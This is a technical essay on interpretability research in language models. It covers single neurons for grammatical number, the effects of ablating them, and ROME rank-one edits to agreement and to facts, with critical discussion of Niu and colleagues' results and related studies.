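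Another LLaMA-2 neuron, neuron 5279 in layer 30, is harder to interpret grammatically because it is associated with both singular and plural forms. It is on the list for plural verbs in all four paradigms, and also on the lists for singular nouns, singular reflexive pronouns and masculine reflexive pronouns. One possible explanation is spelling, since English plural verbs (*suffer*), singular nouns (*store*) and singular reflexives (*himself*) all tend to lack a final *-s*. The neuron might also simply affect many common words. Niu and colleagues do not discuss it, but either explanation would fit their claim that the neurons hold patterns of expression. In GPT-2, neuron 1871 of layer 7 similarly appears for plural nouns in two paradigms and for singular nouns in the two that add an adjective.

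Reflexive pronouns in BERT raise the same doubt on a smaller scale. Neuron 942 in layer 7 is on both the masculine and the feminine list, so it cannot separate *himself* from *herself*. The only neuron listed for singular reflexives, 1712 in layer 9, is also on the feminine list. English has so few reflexive pronouns that a neuron for "singular" would be hard to tell apart from one that favours *herself*.

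### Number units before the knowledge-neuron thesis

Researchers had found single units for grammatical number before the term "knowledge neuron" existed. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) studied an LSTM, a network that reads one word at a time and carries a memory from each word to the next. They found that long-distance number agreement depended largely on two "number units".

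The resemblance to BERT's two neurons is partly superficial. The LSTM's units stored the subject's number until the verb appeared, whereas the BERT search covered only the position of the missing word. Lakretz and colleagues also found that other units, which tracked sentence structure, partly controlled the number units. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) describes one such "syntax unit", whose activity followed the link between the main subject and its verb across various constructions. The BERT search found no counterpart to these units and was very unlikely to find one.

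Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) studied transformers in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*. They used causal mediation analysis, which changes an internal component and measures how much of the effect on the output passes through it. They found two distinct mechanisms for subject–verb agreement, depending on the structure of the sentence, and sentences with similar structures relied on similar sets of neurons. Niu and colleagues call this work "purely observational", although its method relies on interventions. They present their own result as extending it from sets of neurons (the top 5%) to individual ones.

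The two approaches also treat weak neurons differently. Mueller and colleagues found that in multilingual BERT, a set of neurons strongly favours the grammatical verb form while many more weakly favour the wrong one, so the model as a whole only weakly favours the right form. A search that keeps only the neurons with the highest positive scores would find the first group and miss the second. It could make agreement seem to depend on a few neurons even where it depends on many.

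### One per cent of a model's units

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest study of this kind, covering all 67 BLiMP paradigms in seven open models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. Its method comes from brain imaging. A model reads a paradigm's grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and the researchers compare the size of each unit's activation at the last token between the two conditions. They then select the 1% of units with the largest difference, as measured by a *t*-test, as the units for that paradigm.

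Kryvosheieva and colleagues fixed a weakness of the BERT search by choosing units on one half of the sentence pairs and testing them on the other. When they selected units from each half of a paradigm separately, the two sets overlapped by 63% to 95%, whereas two random selections of 1% of the units would share about 1% of their members. As a control, they took only grammatical sentences, labelled half of them "ungrammatical" at random, and repeated the procedure. The overlap fell to 1.03%, so the units selected originally were not just unusually active ones.

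They then set the selected units to zero and measured how often the model still preferred the grammatical sentence. Accuracy fell by 7.61 points on average, against 1.68 for randomly chosen units. The margin varies a good deal with the procedure:

| Units removed | Method | Loss with selected units | Loss with random units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | set to zero | 5.34 | 0.97 |
| 1% | set to zero | 7.61 | 1.68 |
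| 5% | set to zero | 15.17 | 12.72 |
| 1% | set to the mean | 7.88 | 5.82 |

The losses also differ widely between models. Accuracy fell by 20.91 points in Gemma and 12.72 in Mistral, while the other five models lost about 3.9 points on average, and DeepSeek only 0.76. These losses cover all 67 paradigms, so they are not specific to agreement. A model that guesses scores 50%, so an average loss of under eight points probably leaves most of the ability in place. The selected units contribute to grammatical judgements, but most of these models lose little accuracy without them.

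Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that agreement paradigms share more units with each other than with paradigms for other grammatical phenomena. Two paradigms within determiner–noun agreement shared 69% of their units on average, compared with 40% for subject–verb agreement and 23% for reflexives. The overlap across different kinds of agreement was 15% to 23%, compared with 6% to 8% between agreement and other phenomena. The researchers conclude that agreement is a meaningful category inside these models.

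In BERT, by contrast, determiners, nouns and verbs had mostly separate neurons. The difference is largest for the two directions of determiner–noun agreement, which share neither number neuron in BERT but share 86% of their units in the seven newer models, the highest overlap of any pair. The different tasks may explain this. BERT had to predict a missing word, so its neurons depend on which word is missing. The seven models had already processed the complete sentence, and "that horses" is the same mismatch whichever word the test varies. Units that respond to a mismatch can serve both directions of the rule even if the model uses different neurons to predict a determiner and a noun.

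It is less certain whether these units respond specifically to grammar. In another control, Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced a noun or verb in the grammatical sentences with a different word of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but not the grammar. The units that responded to this change overlapped with the agreement units by 13.33%. They take this as evidence that the agreement units mainly capture syntax, since the overlap between kinds of agreement is somewhat higher. But the lowest overlap between kinds of agreement is 15.26%, which is only slightly higher, and the agreement units overlap much less with the units for other grammatical phenomena. Some of the agreement units may therefore respond to any unexpected word.

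### How one per cent differs from two neurons

In these models, 1% comes to between about 675 and 1,310 units. The same share of BERT's MLP neurons would be 368, compared with the two that the search picked out. Kryvosheieva and colleagues also chose the percentage in advance, so it doesn't measure how many units agreement needs. Their results show that the top 1% is consistent and has some effect, but they would look much the same whether agreement depended on fifty units or five thousand.

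The units also differ. In their main analysis, Kryvosheieva and colleagues treat each coordinate of the vector that a whole transformer layer passes to the next as a unit. The nonlinearity in an MLP layer acts on each neuron separately, but nothing similar acts separately on each coordinate of that vector, so there is less reason to expect one piece of information to be kept in one coordinate.

This difference affects how concentrated a behaviour looks. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the components behind subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, first among the MLP neurons and then among the coordinates of the MLP layers' outputs. The sets of neurons were about 100 times smaller than the sets of output coordinates. A behaviour that involves hundreds of output coordinates may therefore involve only a handful of neurons,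 so the two findings do not have to conflict.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues ran a separate search over the outputs of attention and MLP layers. Agreement mostly involved MLP units, while phenomena such as the link between a question word and its distant gap mostly involved attention. This supports looking for agreement in MLP layers, at least for nearby words. But they recorded the MLP outputs after the second matrix, so these units are not the neurons described in the knowledge-neuron thesis.

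### Neuron counts in newer models

Several recent studies directly count the MLP neurons needed to control a model's choice of verb. Their counts range from one leading neuron in a layer to a couple of hundred in a whole model.

*On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024) reports that, in one influential MLP layer of Gemma 2B, neuron 2069 contributes most of the layer's effect on verb number. The neuron promotes plural verbs when its activation is positive and singular verbs when it is negative, while BERT uses two neurons to handle both. Other influential MLP neurons showed a similar pattern.

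Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, studied how Pythia-1b chooses the verb after phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet". Eighteen of the model's roughly 131,000 MLP neurons and one attention head accounted for most of the behaviour. Replacing the activations of these neurons and the head with average values removed 78% of the model's preference for the correct verb. Inserting their activations from a sentence whose subject had the opposite grammatical number moved the preference 83% of the way to the opposite verb. The figures were 73% and 82% on natural sentences from Wikipedia.

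The count of eighteen neurons covers only one route through the model, and Yao and colleagues say that other components also carry grammatical number. They chose and pruned the neurons partly by hand. They also left out the first MLP layer because disabling it damages the model in general, but they suspect that this layer constructs the number information.

They also found that the number of neurons involved changes during training. Pythia-1b had learned agreement within the first 2% of its training, when many neurons were involved. Its accuracy then stayed about the same while the set of neurons shrank. They saw the same pattern in most of the ten versions of a smaller model they tested. A neuron count is therefore weak evidence about what kind of information the neurons hold, because it depends partly on how long the model has trained, even when the behaviour hardly changes.

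These studies also suggest a reason, besides the tokeniser, why BERT's plural neuron was so much more regular than its singular one. In Pythia-1b, the neurons at the subject respond strongly to plural nouns, but respond to singular nouns about as much as to words that are not nouns. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, found something similar using sparse autoencoders, which translate a model's internal vectors into short lists of features. In the small model Pythia-70m, removing or adding plural features changed the verb more effectively than doing the same with singular ones, and they report similar results for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They propose that the model marks the plural and treats the singular as the absence of that mark. If BERT does the same, a search for a singular neuron would give less regular results.

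Arora and colleagues come closest to comparing grammar and facts with one method in a newer model. They found that about 200 of the roughly 459,000 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were enough to reproduce the choice of verb almost perfectly. They then used the same attribution method on the instruction-tuned version, with questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For that one question, 257 neurons passed their threshold.

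The two totals measure different things, so their similarity is only suggestive. It takes 200 neurons to reproduce a behaviour across many sentences, while 257 neurons score above a fixed cut-off on a single prompt. The Dallas question also requires two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin.

One neuron from the second experiment resembles BERT's number neurons more closely. Neuron 8079 in layer 23 responds to statements about state capitals, and Arora and colleagues tested it on 50 questions about different cities. By scaling its activation, they could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most cases. The neuron affects a whole category of answers, including Austin, much as neuron 1094 in layer 9 of BERT affects plural determiners.

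## What changes when the number neurons are switched off?

When Niu and colleagues suppressed neuron 1094 in layer 9, BERT became less likely to fill the blank in sentences like "Carl cures ___ horses" with plural words such as *those*, *several* and *two*. This suggests that the neuron has something to do with grammatical number. But BERT still rarely preferred *that* to *those*, which is part of Niu and colleagues' case against treating the neuron as a store of knowledge.

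### The effect on 24 words

Niu and colleagues suppressed each number neuron and measured how the probabilities of 24 words changed at the blank. All 24 can come before a noun, but the search had used only the four demonstratives.

| Group | Words |
|---|---|
| Demonstratives | *this*, *that*, *these*, *those* |
| Other plural determiners | *two*, *both*, *multiple*, *several*, *various* |
| Other singular determiners | *one*, *a*, *an*, *every* |
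| Determiners without number agreement | *the*, *some*, *any*, *all*, *my*, *our* |
| Adjectives | *single*, *unique*, *sole*, *scattered*, *unified* |

They expressed each result as a relative change:

$$\text{change} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{\min(p_{\text{after}},\ p_{\text{before}})}$$

Dividing by the smaller probability puts rises and falls on the same scale. A word that becomes twice as likely scores +1, one that becomes half as likely scores −1, and a fourfold fall scores −3. Falls therefore look larger than they would as ordinary percentages, which stop at −100%. If Dai and colleagues used ordinary percentages, the 29.03% drop they found for facts would be about −0.41 on this scale. The formula also ignores a word's initial probability, so a rise from 0.0001 to 0.0004 scores the same as one from 0.1 to 0.4.

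For each word, Niu and colleagues used a *t*-test with a 5% threshold to test the hypothesis that suppression has no effect. They treated the probabilities before and after suppression as two separate groups. This is cautious in one respect, because both groups come from the same prompts and a paired test would have been more sensitive. But the prompts reuse the same nouns and sentence frames, so they are not independent observations, and the test may overstate the certainty of the result. With 24 words and two neurons, one would also expect two or three "significant" results by chance, so the overall pattern is better evidence than the result for any single word.

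The plural neuron shows that pattern clearly. Suppressing it made all the plural determiners significantly less likely and most of the singular ones more likely, and had little effect on words without number agreement. The drops for *these* and *those* were almost guaranteed, because the search's scores closely track the effect of suppression. But the search never scored *several* or *every*, or *this* and *that* before a plural noun, so the changes in those cases are new evidence.

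The rises need a further check, because probabilities add up to 1 and making some words less likely must make others more likely. If the neuron only promoted plural words, suppressing it would raise the probabilities of all other words by the same proportion. But the words without number agreement changed much less than the singular ones, so the neuron seems to make singular words less likely as well as making plural words more likely.

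Suppressing the singular neuron, 2096 in layer 10, mostly had a weaker, opposite effect. Niu and colleagues find this unsurprising, because the search had not returned that neuron for every singular combination. The tokeniser's splitting of plural endings probably does not fully explain the effects of suppression, because they were similar in the paradigms with irregular nouns, and plurals like *mice* have no ending to split off.

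### Can zeroing a neuron do unrelated damage?

Setting a neuron's activation to zero is not always the same as switching it off. If a neuron has an activation of about 2 in every sentence, later layers have learned to work with that constant, and removing it could disrupt them even if the neuron has nothing to do with number. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits an attention head's output into an average part and a part that varies with the input. Zeroing removes both parts, while mean ablation, which sets the output to its average, removes only the varying part. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) adds that zeroing even an irrelevant component could disrupt relevant ones in later layers, because all components read from and write to the same vector.

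In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish two ways that replacing a component's output can harm a model. Deletion removes the information the component carried. Spoofing inserts false information, so the model treats the input as a different one, or as something unlike anything in its training. To separate the two, they looked for the constant replacement that does the least harm. Any constant deletes the same information, so any extra harm from using zero instead must come from spoofing.

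They tried this on GPT-2 small, using sentences that the model has to complete with the right one of two names. For the median component, replacing its output with the best constant did 11.1% as much harm as replacing it with zero, and 33.0% as much as using its average. So most of the importance these components seemed to have when set to zero came from the choice of zero.

That is a serious problem for zeroing in general, but the components in this test were whole attention heads and MLP layers. The problem should be much smaller for a single neuron whose activation is usually close to zero. The neurons that Dai and colleagues found for facts had an average activation close to zero on the comparison texts. Their comparison neurons, chosen for high activation, averaged between 2.2 and 2.5 on every kind of text. Zeroing moves those neurons much further from their usual values, yet it barely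 lowered the probability of the correct answer. If zeroing did much general damage to BERT, the damage should have shown up there.

Setting units to their average activation can do significantly more damage than setting them to zero, as *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found in the image classifiers it examined.

Niu and colleagues don't report average activations for the number neurons, but the selective effects partly answer the objection that zeroing a neuron causes general damage. Such damage is very unlikely to lower the probability of plural words, raise that of singular words and leave most others alone, and then do roughly the reverse when the other neuron is zeroed.

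If neuron 1094 is active before plural nouns and close to zero before singular ones, setting it to zero is a more specific kind of spoofing, because it effectively marks the noun as singular. The rise in singular words might then come from this false signal rather than the loss of a true one. The neuron would still be related to number, but the size of the shift would overstate how much BERT depends on it. Replacing the activation with its average over singular and plural prompts would test that dependence more fairly.

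*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* adds that such interventions can show that a unit is necessary for a behaviour, but not that it is sufficient. It is doubtful that the number neurons are even necessary, because BERT usually chooses the right determiner without them.

### Grammar, meaning or frequency?

Suppressing the plural neuron made *scattered* significantly less likely, although grammar allows phrases like "scattered rioting". *Any*, *all*, *unified*, *single*, *unique* and *sole* shifted too, though by less than the words that strictly require one number. "Sole breadwinners", for example, is rare but grammatical. A neuron that followed the grammatical rule exactly would affect only words that require a plural or a singular noun. Niu and colleagues conclude that only "superficial cues such as word co-occurrence frequency" can completely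 account for the pattern.

The evidence counts against a neuron that encodes the agreement rule and nothing else. It is less clear whether it supports the frequency explanation, because these words also differ in meaning. One horse can't be scattered across a field, and *sole* and *single* mean that there is only one of something. A neuron that represented "more than one" would favour *scattered* over *sole*, just as a neuron that followed word frequencies would. Niu and colleagues say that *scattered* appears more often with plural nouns "because of its meaning", and they call the effect a semantic bias. If meaning causes the frequencies, a shift that matches them doesn't rule out meaning as the explanation.

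*Every* helps to separate the two. "Every horse" usually refers to many horses, but *every* takes a singular noun. Niu and colleagues list it with *one* and *a* among the words the effect extends to. Its inclusion is hard to explain if the neuron represents only plural meaning, but grammar and frequency both predict it.

None of these explanations easily accounts for the singular neuron. Suppressing it had the opposite effect to suppressing the plural neuron on every word except *single*, *unique* and *sole*. If it promoted words with a singular meaning, or words that often come before singular nouns, those three should have become less likely. The prompts may be partly responsible. In "Carl cures ___ horse", the blank needs a determiner, and "Carl cures sole horse" is ungrammatical for reasons unrelated to number. Making the singular determiners less likely could leave more probability for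 words that don't fit the blank at all.

Niu and colleagues could have tested the frequency explanation more directly by counting how often each word precedes plural nouns in a large body of text. If frequency explains the shifts, the sizes of the shifts should follow these counts, even among words with the same grammar and similar meanings. Niu and colleagues report no such counts, so the frequency explanation is plausible but not established.

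The experiment also covers only half of what an MLP neuron does. In the key-value picture, a neuron's key determines when it is active, and its value promotes certain words. The 24 words are evidence only about the value. The key could respond to plural nouns in general while the value promotes whatever words tend to come before them, including *scattered*. This would be a natural way for a model to use information about number, since models are trained to predict words. A loose pattern in the words a neuron promotes therefore doesn't show how general the information behind it is.

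### A large shift and the same choice

A word's probability can change several times over while the model's choice stays the same. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Invented example | Before | After | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of *those* | 0.20 | 0.05 | −3 |
| Probability of *that* | 0.001 | 0.004 | +3 |
| Ratio of *those* to *that* | 200 to 1 | 12.5 to 1 | |

Suppressing the neurons made *those* four times less likely and *that* four times more likely, so the ratio between them shrank by a factor of 16. But *those* is still much more likely than *that*, so BLiMP counts the item as correct. If the ratio shrank by the same factor in every sentence, BERT's choice would change only where the correct word was originally less than 16 times as likely as the wrong one.

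The real results are similar. Suppression lowered BERT's accuracy by only a few points in the four paradigms where the determiner varies:

| Paradigm | Before | After | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular nouns | 100% | 94.8% | 5.2 |
| Irregular nouns | 99.5% | 96.9% | 2.6 |
| With an adjective | 97.1% | 94.4% | 2.7 |
| With an adjective and irregular nouns | 97.4% | 95.4% | 2.0 |

BERT got all 1,000 regular-noun pairs right before suppression, and suppressing the number neurons changed its choice in 52 of them. Niu and colleagues infer that these neurons hold a high concentration of information but that "the final decision still lies with the rest of the model".

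They count this as evidence against the knowledge-neuron thesis, but it is fairly weak. Removing information about the right answer doesn't give the model a wrong answer to prefer. A model that lost the fact that Ottawa is Canada's capital might still rank Ottawa first because it is a well-known Canadian city. The information could also be stored in more than one place. Dai and colleagues had already pointed out that facts spread over more neurons would require changes to more neurons, and they called their experiments a proof of concept. The small loss of accuracy does refute the stronger claim that the two number neurons alone decide which determiner BERT uses.

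Niu and colleagues also suppressed the neurons they had found for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 and LLaMA-2. In GPT-2, suppressing the singular neurons made singular verbs significantly less likely and had almost no effect on plural verbs. Suppressing the plural neurons had a larger effect. The changes were less pronounced in LLaMA-2, the larger model. Niu and colleagues explain that as a model grows, "the relative importance of each neuron becomes smaller".

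That is plausible, but they also suppressed fewer neurons in LLaMA-2. For regular verbs, they listed five singular and ten plural neurons in GPT-2, but only one singular and three plural in LLaMA-2, which has nearly ten times as many MLP neurons. Suppressing fewer neurons in a larger model should have less effect, whatever those neurons store. Arora and colleagues needed about 200 neurons to reproduce the choice of verb in Llama 3.1 8B, which is similar in size to LLaMA-2.

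When researchers remove the same share of units from each model, a model's size is a poor predictor of how much accuracy it loses. In the study by Kryvosheieva and colleagues, Mistral (7.2 billion parameters) lost far more accuracy than DeepSeek (6.9 billion). GPT-2 XL, their smallest model at 1.5 billion, also lost more than DeepSeek, with a drop of 4.13 points.

### How reliable are knowledge-neuron edits to facts?

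Niu and colleagues argue that the same weakness appears with facts. They cite *Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which compared ten editing methods on two larger models, T5-XL (3 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). This is a different team from the one that studied Pythia-1b. The comparison used two datasets, ZsRE, which consists of factual questions, and CounterFact, which consists of false statements to which a model assigns low probability before the edit.

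Reliability is the share of edits after which the new answer ranks first. Yao and colleagues also measured locality, the share of prompts outside the scope of the edit for which the prediction stays the same. The knowledge-neuron method did poorly on both:

| Dataset | Model | Reliability | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZsRE | T5-XL | 22.51% | 16.43% |
| ZsRE | GPT-J | 11.34% | 90.03% |
| CounterFact | T5-XL | 47.86% | 57.10% |
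| CounterFact | GPT-J | 1.66% | 58.28% |

Niu and colleagues quote only the reliability figures, as a sign that editing the neurons has too little effect to overturn a prediction. The locality figures suggest that the edits had a large effect, but much of it was on predictions that should have stayed the same. On CounterFact, the edits to GPT-J produced the intended answer in 1.66% of cases but changed about 42% of those predictions. On ZsRE, the edits to T5-XL changed about 84% of them.

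Part of the reason may be that facts of the same kind share neurons. CounterFact tests locality by asking about the same relation for a similar subject. In BERT, Dai and colleagues found that two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, out of about four per fact. Before rewriting a fact, they tried to limit this overlap by keeping only the neurons shared by fewer than 10% of the relation's other facts. A neuron shared by many facts is more like the number neurons, which serve a whole class of nouns, than like a record of one fact.

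It is tempting to set the 5.2% for grammar beside these reliability figures, but the experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | Grammar | Facts in BERT | Facts in larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Niu and colleagues | Dai and colleagues | Yao and colleagues |
| Intervention | set activations to zero | subtract the old answer's word vector and add the new one's | add scaled word vectors |
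| Change that counts | the ungrammatical word overtakes the grammatical one | the new answer ranks first | the new answer ranks first |
| Result | 2.0 to 5.2% | 34.4% | 1.66 to 47.86% |

For grammar, the wrong word only has to become more likely than one other word, whereas an edited answer has to become more likely than every other word in the vocabulary. That makes grammar easier to change. But zeroing a neuron doesn't push the model towards any particular word, while the edits to facts promote the new answer, which makes grammar harder to change. Nobody has measured the size of either effect. It is also slightly unclear how Yao and colleagues edited the neurons, because they mention both adding word vectors and doubling activations, which would strengthen whatever a neuron already promotes.

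Dai and colleagues also report how often the model stopped giving the old answer, whether or not it gave the new one. This happened in 48.5% of their edits, and in 4.7% when they edited random neurons. This rate is closer to what BLiMP measures, though it still comes from rewriting neurons rather than suppressing them.

Their attempt to erase whole relations from BERT matches the grammar experiment better. For each of four relations, such as place of birth, they took the 20 most frequent neurons and set their value vectors to zero. This removes a neuron's contribution to the layer's output, as suppression does, but at every position in the text. They measured the effect by perplexity, which rises as the model gives lower probabilities to the correct words. Perplexity rose by between 36.7% and 141.2% on the erased relations and by between 1.1% and 10.1% on others.

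For places of birth, perplexity rose from 1,450 to 2,996, so the typical probability of the right answer roughly halved, though it was already below one in a thousand. The shift was selective, as with the number neurons, but that doesn't show whether the model's choices changed, and Dai and colleagues do not report how many answers did.

Niu and colleagues claim that the knowledge-neuron thesis "applies just as reliably to syntactic phenomena". In BERT, this is fair if it means the same search finds neurons for both grammar and facts, and removing those neurons shifts the probabilities of the expected words. Neither result gives reliable control over the model's answers. The evidence also doesn't show that grammar and facts are equally easy to edit. Showing that would require applying the same intervention to both in one model, with one chosen wrong answer for each prompt and comparable starting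 probabilities.

The low reliability for facts is also due to this editing method, since ROME made the new answer rank first in more than 99% of cases on both datasets in GPT-J.

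## What does a rank-one edit change in agreement and in facts?

Suppressing the number neurons rarely changed BERT's choice of word, so it shows little about what happens when an edit works. ROME nearly always makes a model give the new answer to an edited factual prompt, so Niu and colleagues could use it to test what else changes. They found that very little else does, whether the edit concerns a verb or a capital city, and concluded that ROME alters patterns of words but not knowledge. Judging that conclusion requires knowing how ROME works, because the method itself limits what an edit can affect.

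### How ROME edits a layer

ROME changes the second matrix, *W*, of a single MLP layer in the middle of the model. Meng and colleagues treat this matrix as one memory, so a key *k* here is the list of activations of all the layer's neurons at one position in the text. The value is the layer's output, *Wk*. ROME changes Canada's capital to Rome in three steps.

The rank-one edit first finds the key for Canada. It puts the word after each of about 50 short random texts, reads the neurons' activations at the subject's last token, and averages them. The average, $k_*$, is specific to Canada, depends little on the preceding words, and contains nothing about capitals.

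Next, before changing any weights, ROME searches for a new value, $v_*$. When this vector replaces the layer's normal output at "Canada", the model completes "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome". The search also tries to keep the model's predictions after "Canada is a" close to what they were, so that it still treats Canada as a country.

Finally, ROME links the key to the value by changing the matrix:

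$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

The matrix *C* describes which activations tend to occur together, estimated from a sample of Wikipedia text. The added term is one column multiplied by one row, so it has rank one, which gives the method its name. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. Of all the changes that achieve this, ROME's disturbs the layer's other associations least, measured by squared error.

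The formula also gives the effect of the edit on any other key *k*:

$$\hat{W}k - Wk = \frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}\,(v_* - Wk_*)$$

The fraction is 1 when *k* is the subject's own key and close to 0 when the two keys have little in common. So a ROME edit adds only a multiple of one fixed vector to the layer's output, and the multiple depends on how closely the current activations resemble the subject's. Suppose a layer has two neurons, *C* is the identity matrix, the edited subject's key is (2, 0) and another subject's key is (0.4, 2). The fraction is then 0.8/4, so the other subject receives a fifth of the change.

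GPT models process text from left to right, so the activations at a word never depend on what comes after it. The edited layer therefore produces the same output at the subject however the sentence continues.

### The authors and the pilots

For agreement, Niu and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL the prompt "The authors near the taxi drivers" and used ROME to change the next word from *are* to *is*. They then tried the edited model on three other sentences. The table leaves out a few words that the model added before the verb in two cases.

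| Beginning of the sentence | Verb before the edit | Verb after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The authors near the taxi drivers | *are* | *is* |
| The authors near the dancers | *are* | *is* |
| The pilots near the taxi drivers | *were* | *are* |
| The pilots near the dancers | *are* | *are* |

The error carried over to another sentence about "the authors", but not to one about "the pilots". Niu and colleagues see the same weakness here as in their factual examples, and say that the edits resemble "at-times brittle patterns of token expression". Agreement is a general rule, so an edit that changed the rule would make the model get the verb wrong for "the pilots" too.

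But we would expect ROME to give this result whatever MLP layers contain. The two sentences about the authors are identical up to *taxi drivers* and *dancers*, so the edited layer's output at *authors* is the same in both. The key at *pilots* is different. If it has little in common with the key at *authors*, the edit adds little to the layer's output, and the verb stays plural. We do learn something from the third sentence, which keeps *taxi drivers* and changes only the subject. Its plural verb indicates that the edit took hold at *authors* and not at the noun next to the verb.

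Researchers want this narrowness when they edit facts. Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's area of work to medicine in GPT-2 XL, then checked whether the edit also affected Robert Millikan, another physicist. ROME left Millikan out of medicine, but two rival editing methods turned him into a medical scientist as well. On CounterFact's prompts about similar subjects, the unedited GPT-2 XL gave the correct answer a higher probability than the new one in 78.1% of cases, compared with 75.4% after ROME edits and 40.4% after ordinary fine-tuning. By the same test, an agreement edit aimed at the authors would have failed if it had also changed the pilots.

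English agreement has exceptions for single words, although one could argue that grammar differs from facts because its rules should have no such exceptions. *News* and *mathematics* look plural but take *is*, and a speaker has to learn this separately for each word. An edit that makes *authors* take *is* but does not change the verb for *pilots* makes the model treat *authors* as a word of this kind. That is false of English, but a model could coherently have learned it about one word.

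Changes to MLP layers can also have broad effects. Suppressing BERT's plural neuron did, because that neuron serves a whole category of nouns. The ROME edit was narrow because its key came from one subject. To test whether ROME can edit the agreement rule, one could average the key over many plural subjects, then try the edited model on other plural nouns.

Niu and colleagues report success rates for ROME on facts, but for agreement they give only this one edit and its three further sentences, so it is unknown how reliably ROME changes a verb or how often the change spreads to other subjects. They could have used BLiMP's subject–verb paradigms to measure both. The examples also show only generated text, not probabilities, so the probability of *is* after *the pilots* may have risen without exceeding that of *are*.

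To test whether the new value carries grammatical number or just a preference for one token, it would have been more informative to vary the verb than the subject. If the edit made *authors* singular, the model should also write *the authors has* and *the authors writes*, but those verbs should stay plural if the edit only promotes the word *is*. Niu and colleagues claim that the edit affects only the altered word, but their published examples vary only the nouns.

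### Two tests on facts

The usual test of whether an edit generalises is to reword the prompt. Meng and colleagues found that after ROME edits, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one on 96.4% of reworded prompts. Yao and colleagues argued that this test is too easy and proposed another, which they called portability. For example, after an edit that moves Watts Humphrey's university education from Trinity College to Harvard, the model should say that he studied in Boston instead of Dublin. The editing methods they compared succeeded on about 90% of reworded prompts but only about 50% of portability prompts.

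Niu and colleagues built two more tests from PARAREL. The first checks whether an edit is symmetric, so that if the capital of Canada is Rome, Rome is also the capital of Canada. It uses *capital* and *capital of*, the only PARAREL relations that link each item to exactly one other. For *capital* (703 items), ROME edits the answer to "The capital of Canada is" from Ottawa to Rome. The edit passes if the model assigns a higher probability to Canada than to Italy after "Rome is the capital of". For *capital of* (234 items), ROME makes Ottawa the capital of Italy, and the edit passes if the model assigns a higher probability to Ottawa than to Rome after "The capital of Italy is".

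Their second test, synonymy, uses people's fields of work. ROME changes the model's completion of "Anaxagoras works in the field of" from *philosophy* to *linguistics*. The edit passes if *linguist* is then more likely than *philosopher* to follow "Anaxagoras is a". To build the test, Niu and colleagues matched 50 fields with occupations and removed entries that made no sense, such as one that gave Mark Mazower's field as "Balkans", which left 568 items.

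| Model | Test | Items | Reliability of the edit | Edits that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | symmetry, *capital of* | 234 | 96.37% | 23.71% |
| GPT-2 XL | symmetry, *capital* | 703 | 99.79% | 25.17% |
| GPT-2 XL | synonymy, *field of work* | 568 | 99.82% | 52.35% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | symmetry, *capital of* | 234 | 100% | 33.40% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | symmetry, *capital* | 703 | 100% | 33.64% |
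| LLaMA-2 7B | synonymy, *field of work* | 568 | 100% | 58.36% |

The pass rates come from Niu and colleagues' online summary. Most of them don't correspond to a whole number of items (23.71% of 234 is about 55.5), so the actual counts may differ slightly. The gap between the last two columns is far too large for this to matter.

More seriously, Niu and colleagues give no pass rates for the unedited models. A model that has learned little about Anaxagoras might rank *linguist* above *philosopher* before any edit, and some items would then pass without the edit's help. The same could happen with obscure capitals. It is therefore hard to tell from the figures how often edits generalise, although the unedited rates could only make ROME look worse.

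### Rome, Ottawa and Canada

The Canada example illustrates the symmetry result. After the edit, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome". But it still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy", and it continued "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada's federalist system of government". The edit did not carry over to prompts that start with the city.

The mechanism explains all three completions. ROME attached the new value to the activations at *Canada*. The prompt "Rome is the capital of" doesn't contain that word, so the model processes it with the activations for *Rome*, where the edit adds little or nothing. The same is true of *Ottawa*. Meng and colleagues described this limitation when they introduced ROME, calling its edits "directional". They wrote that the association from the Space Needle to Seattle is stored separately from the one from Seattle to the Space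 Needle, so changing both takes two edits, while the symmetry test uses only one.

The test also conflicts with locality, the requirement that an edit leave other facts alone, and this affects its pass rates. Rome is already the capital of Italy, so an edit that makes Rome the capital of Canada passes only if Canada becomes more likely than Italy after "Rome is the capital of". That weakens a true, well-known association the edit was not meant to change. Someone who learned that Canada had moved its capital to Rome might reasonably conclude that Rome was now the capital of two countries. Every item in the test has this problem, because each new answer comes from the same relation and is already paired with another subject.

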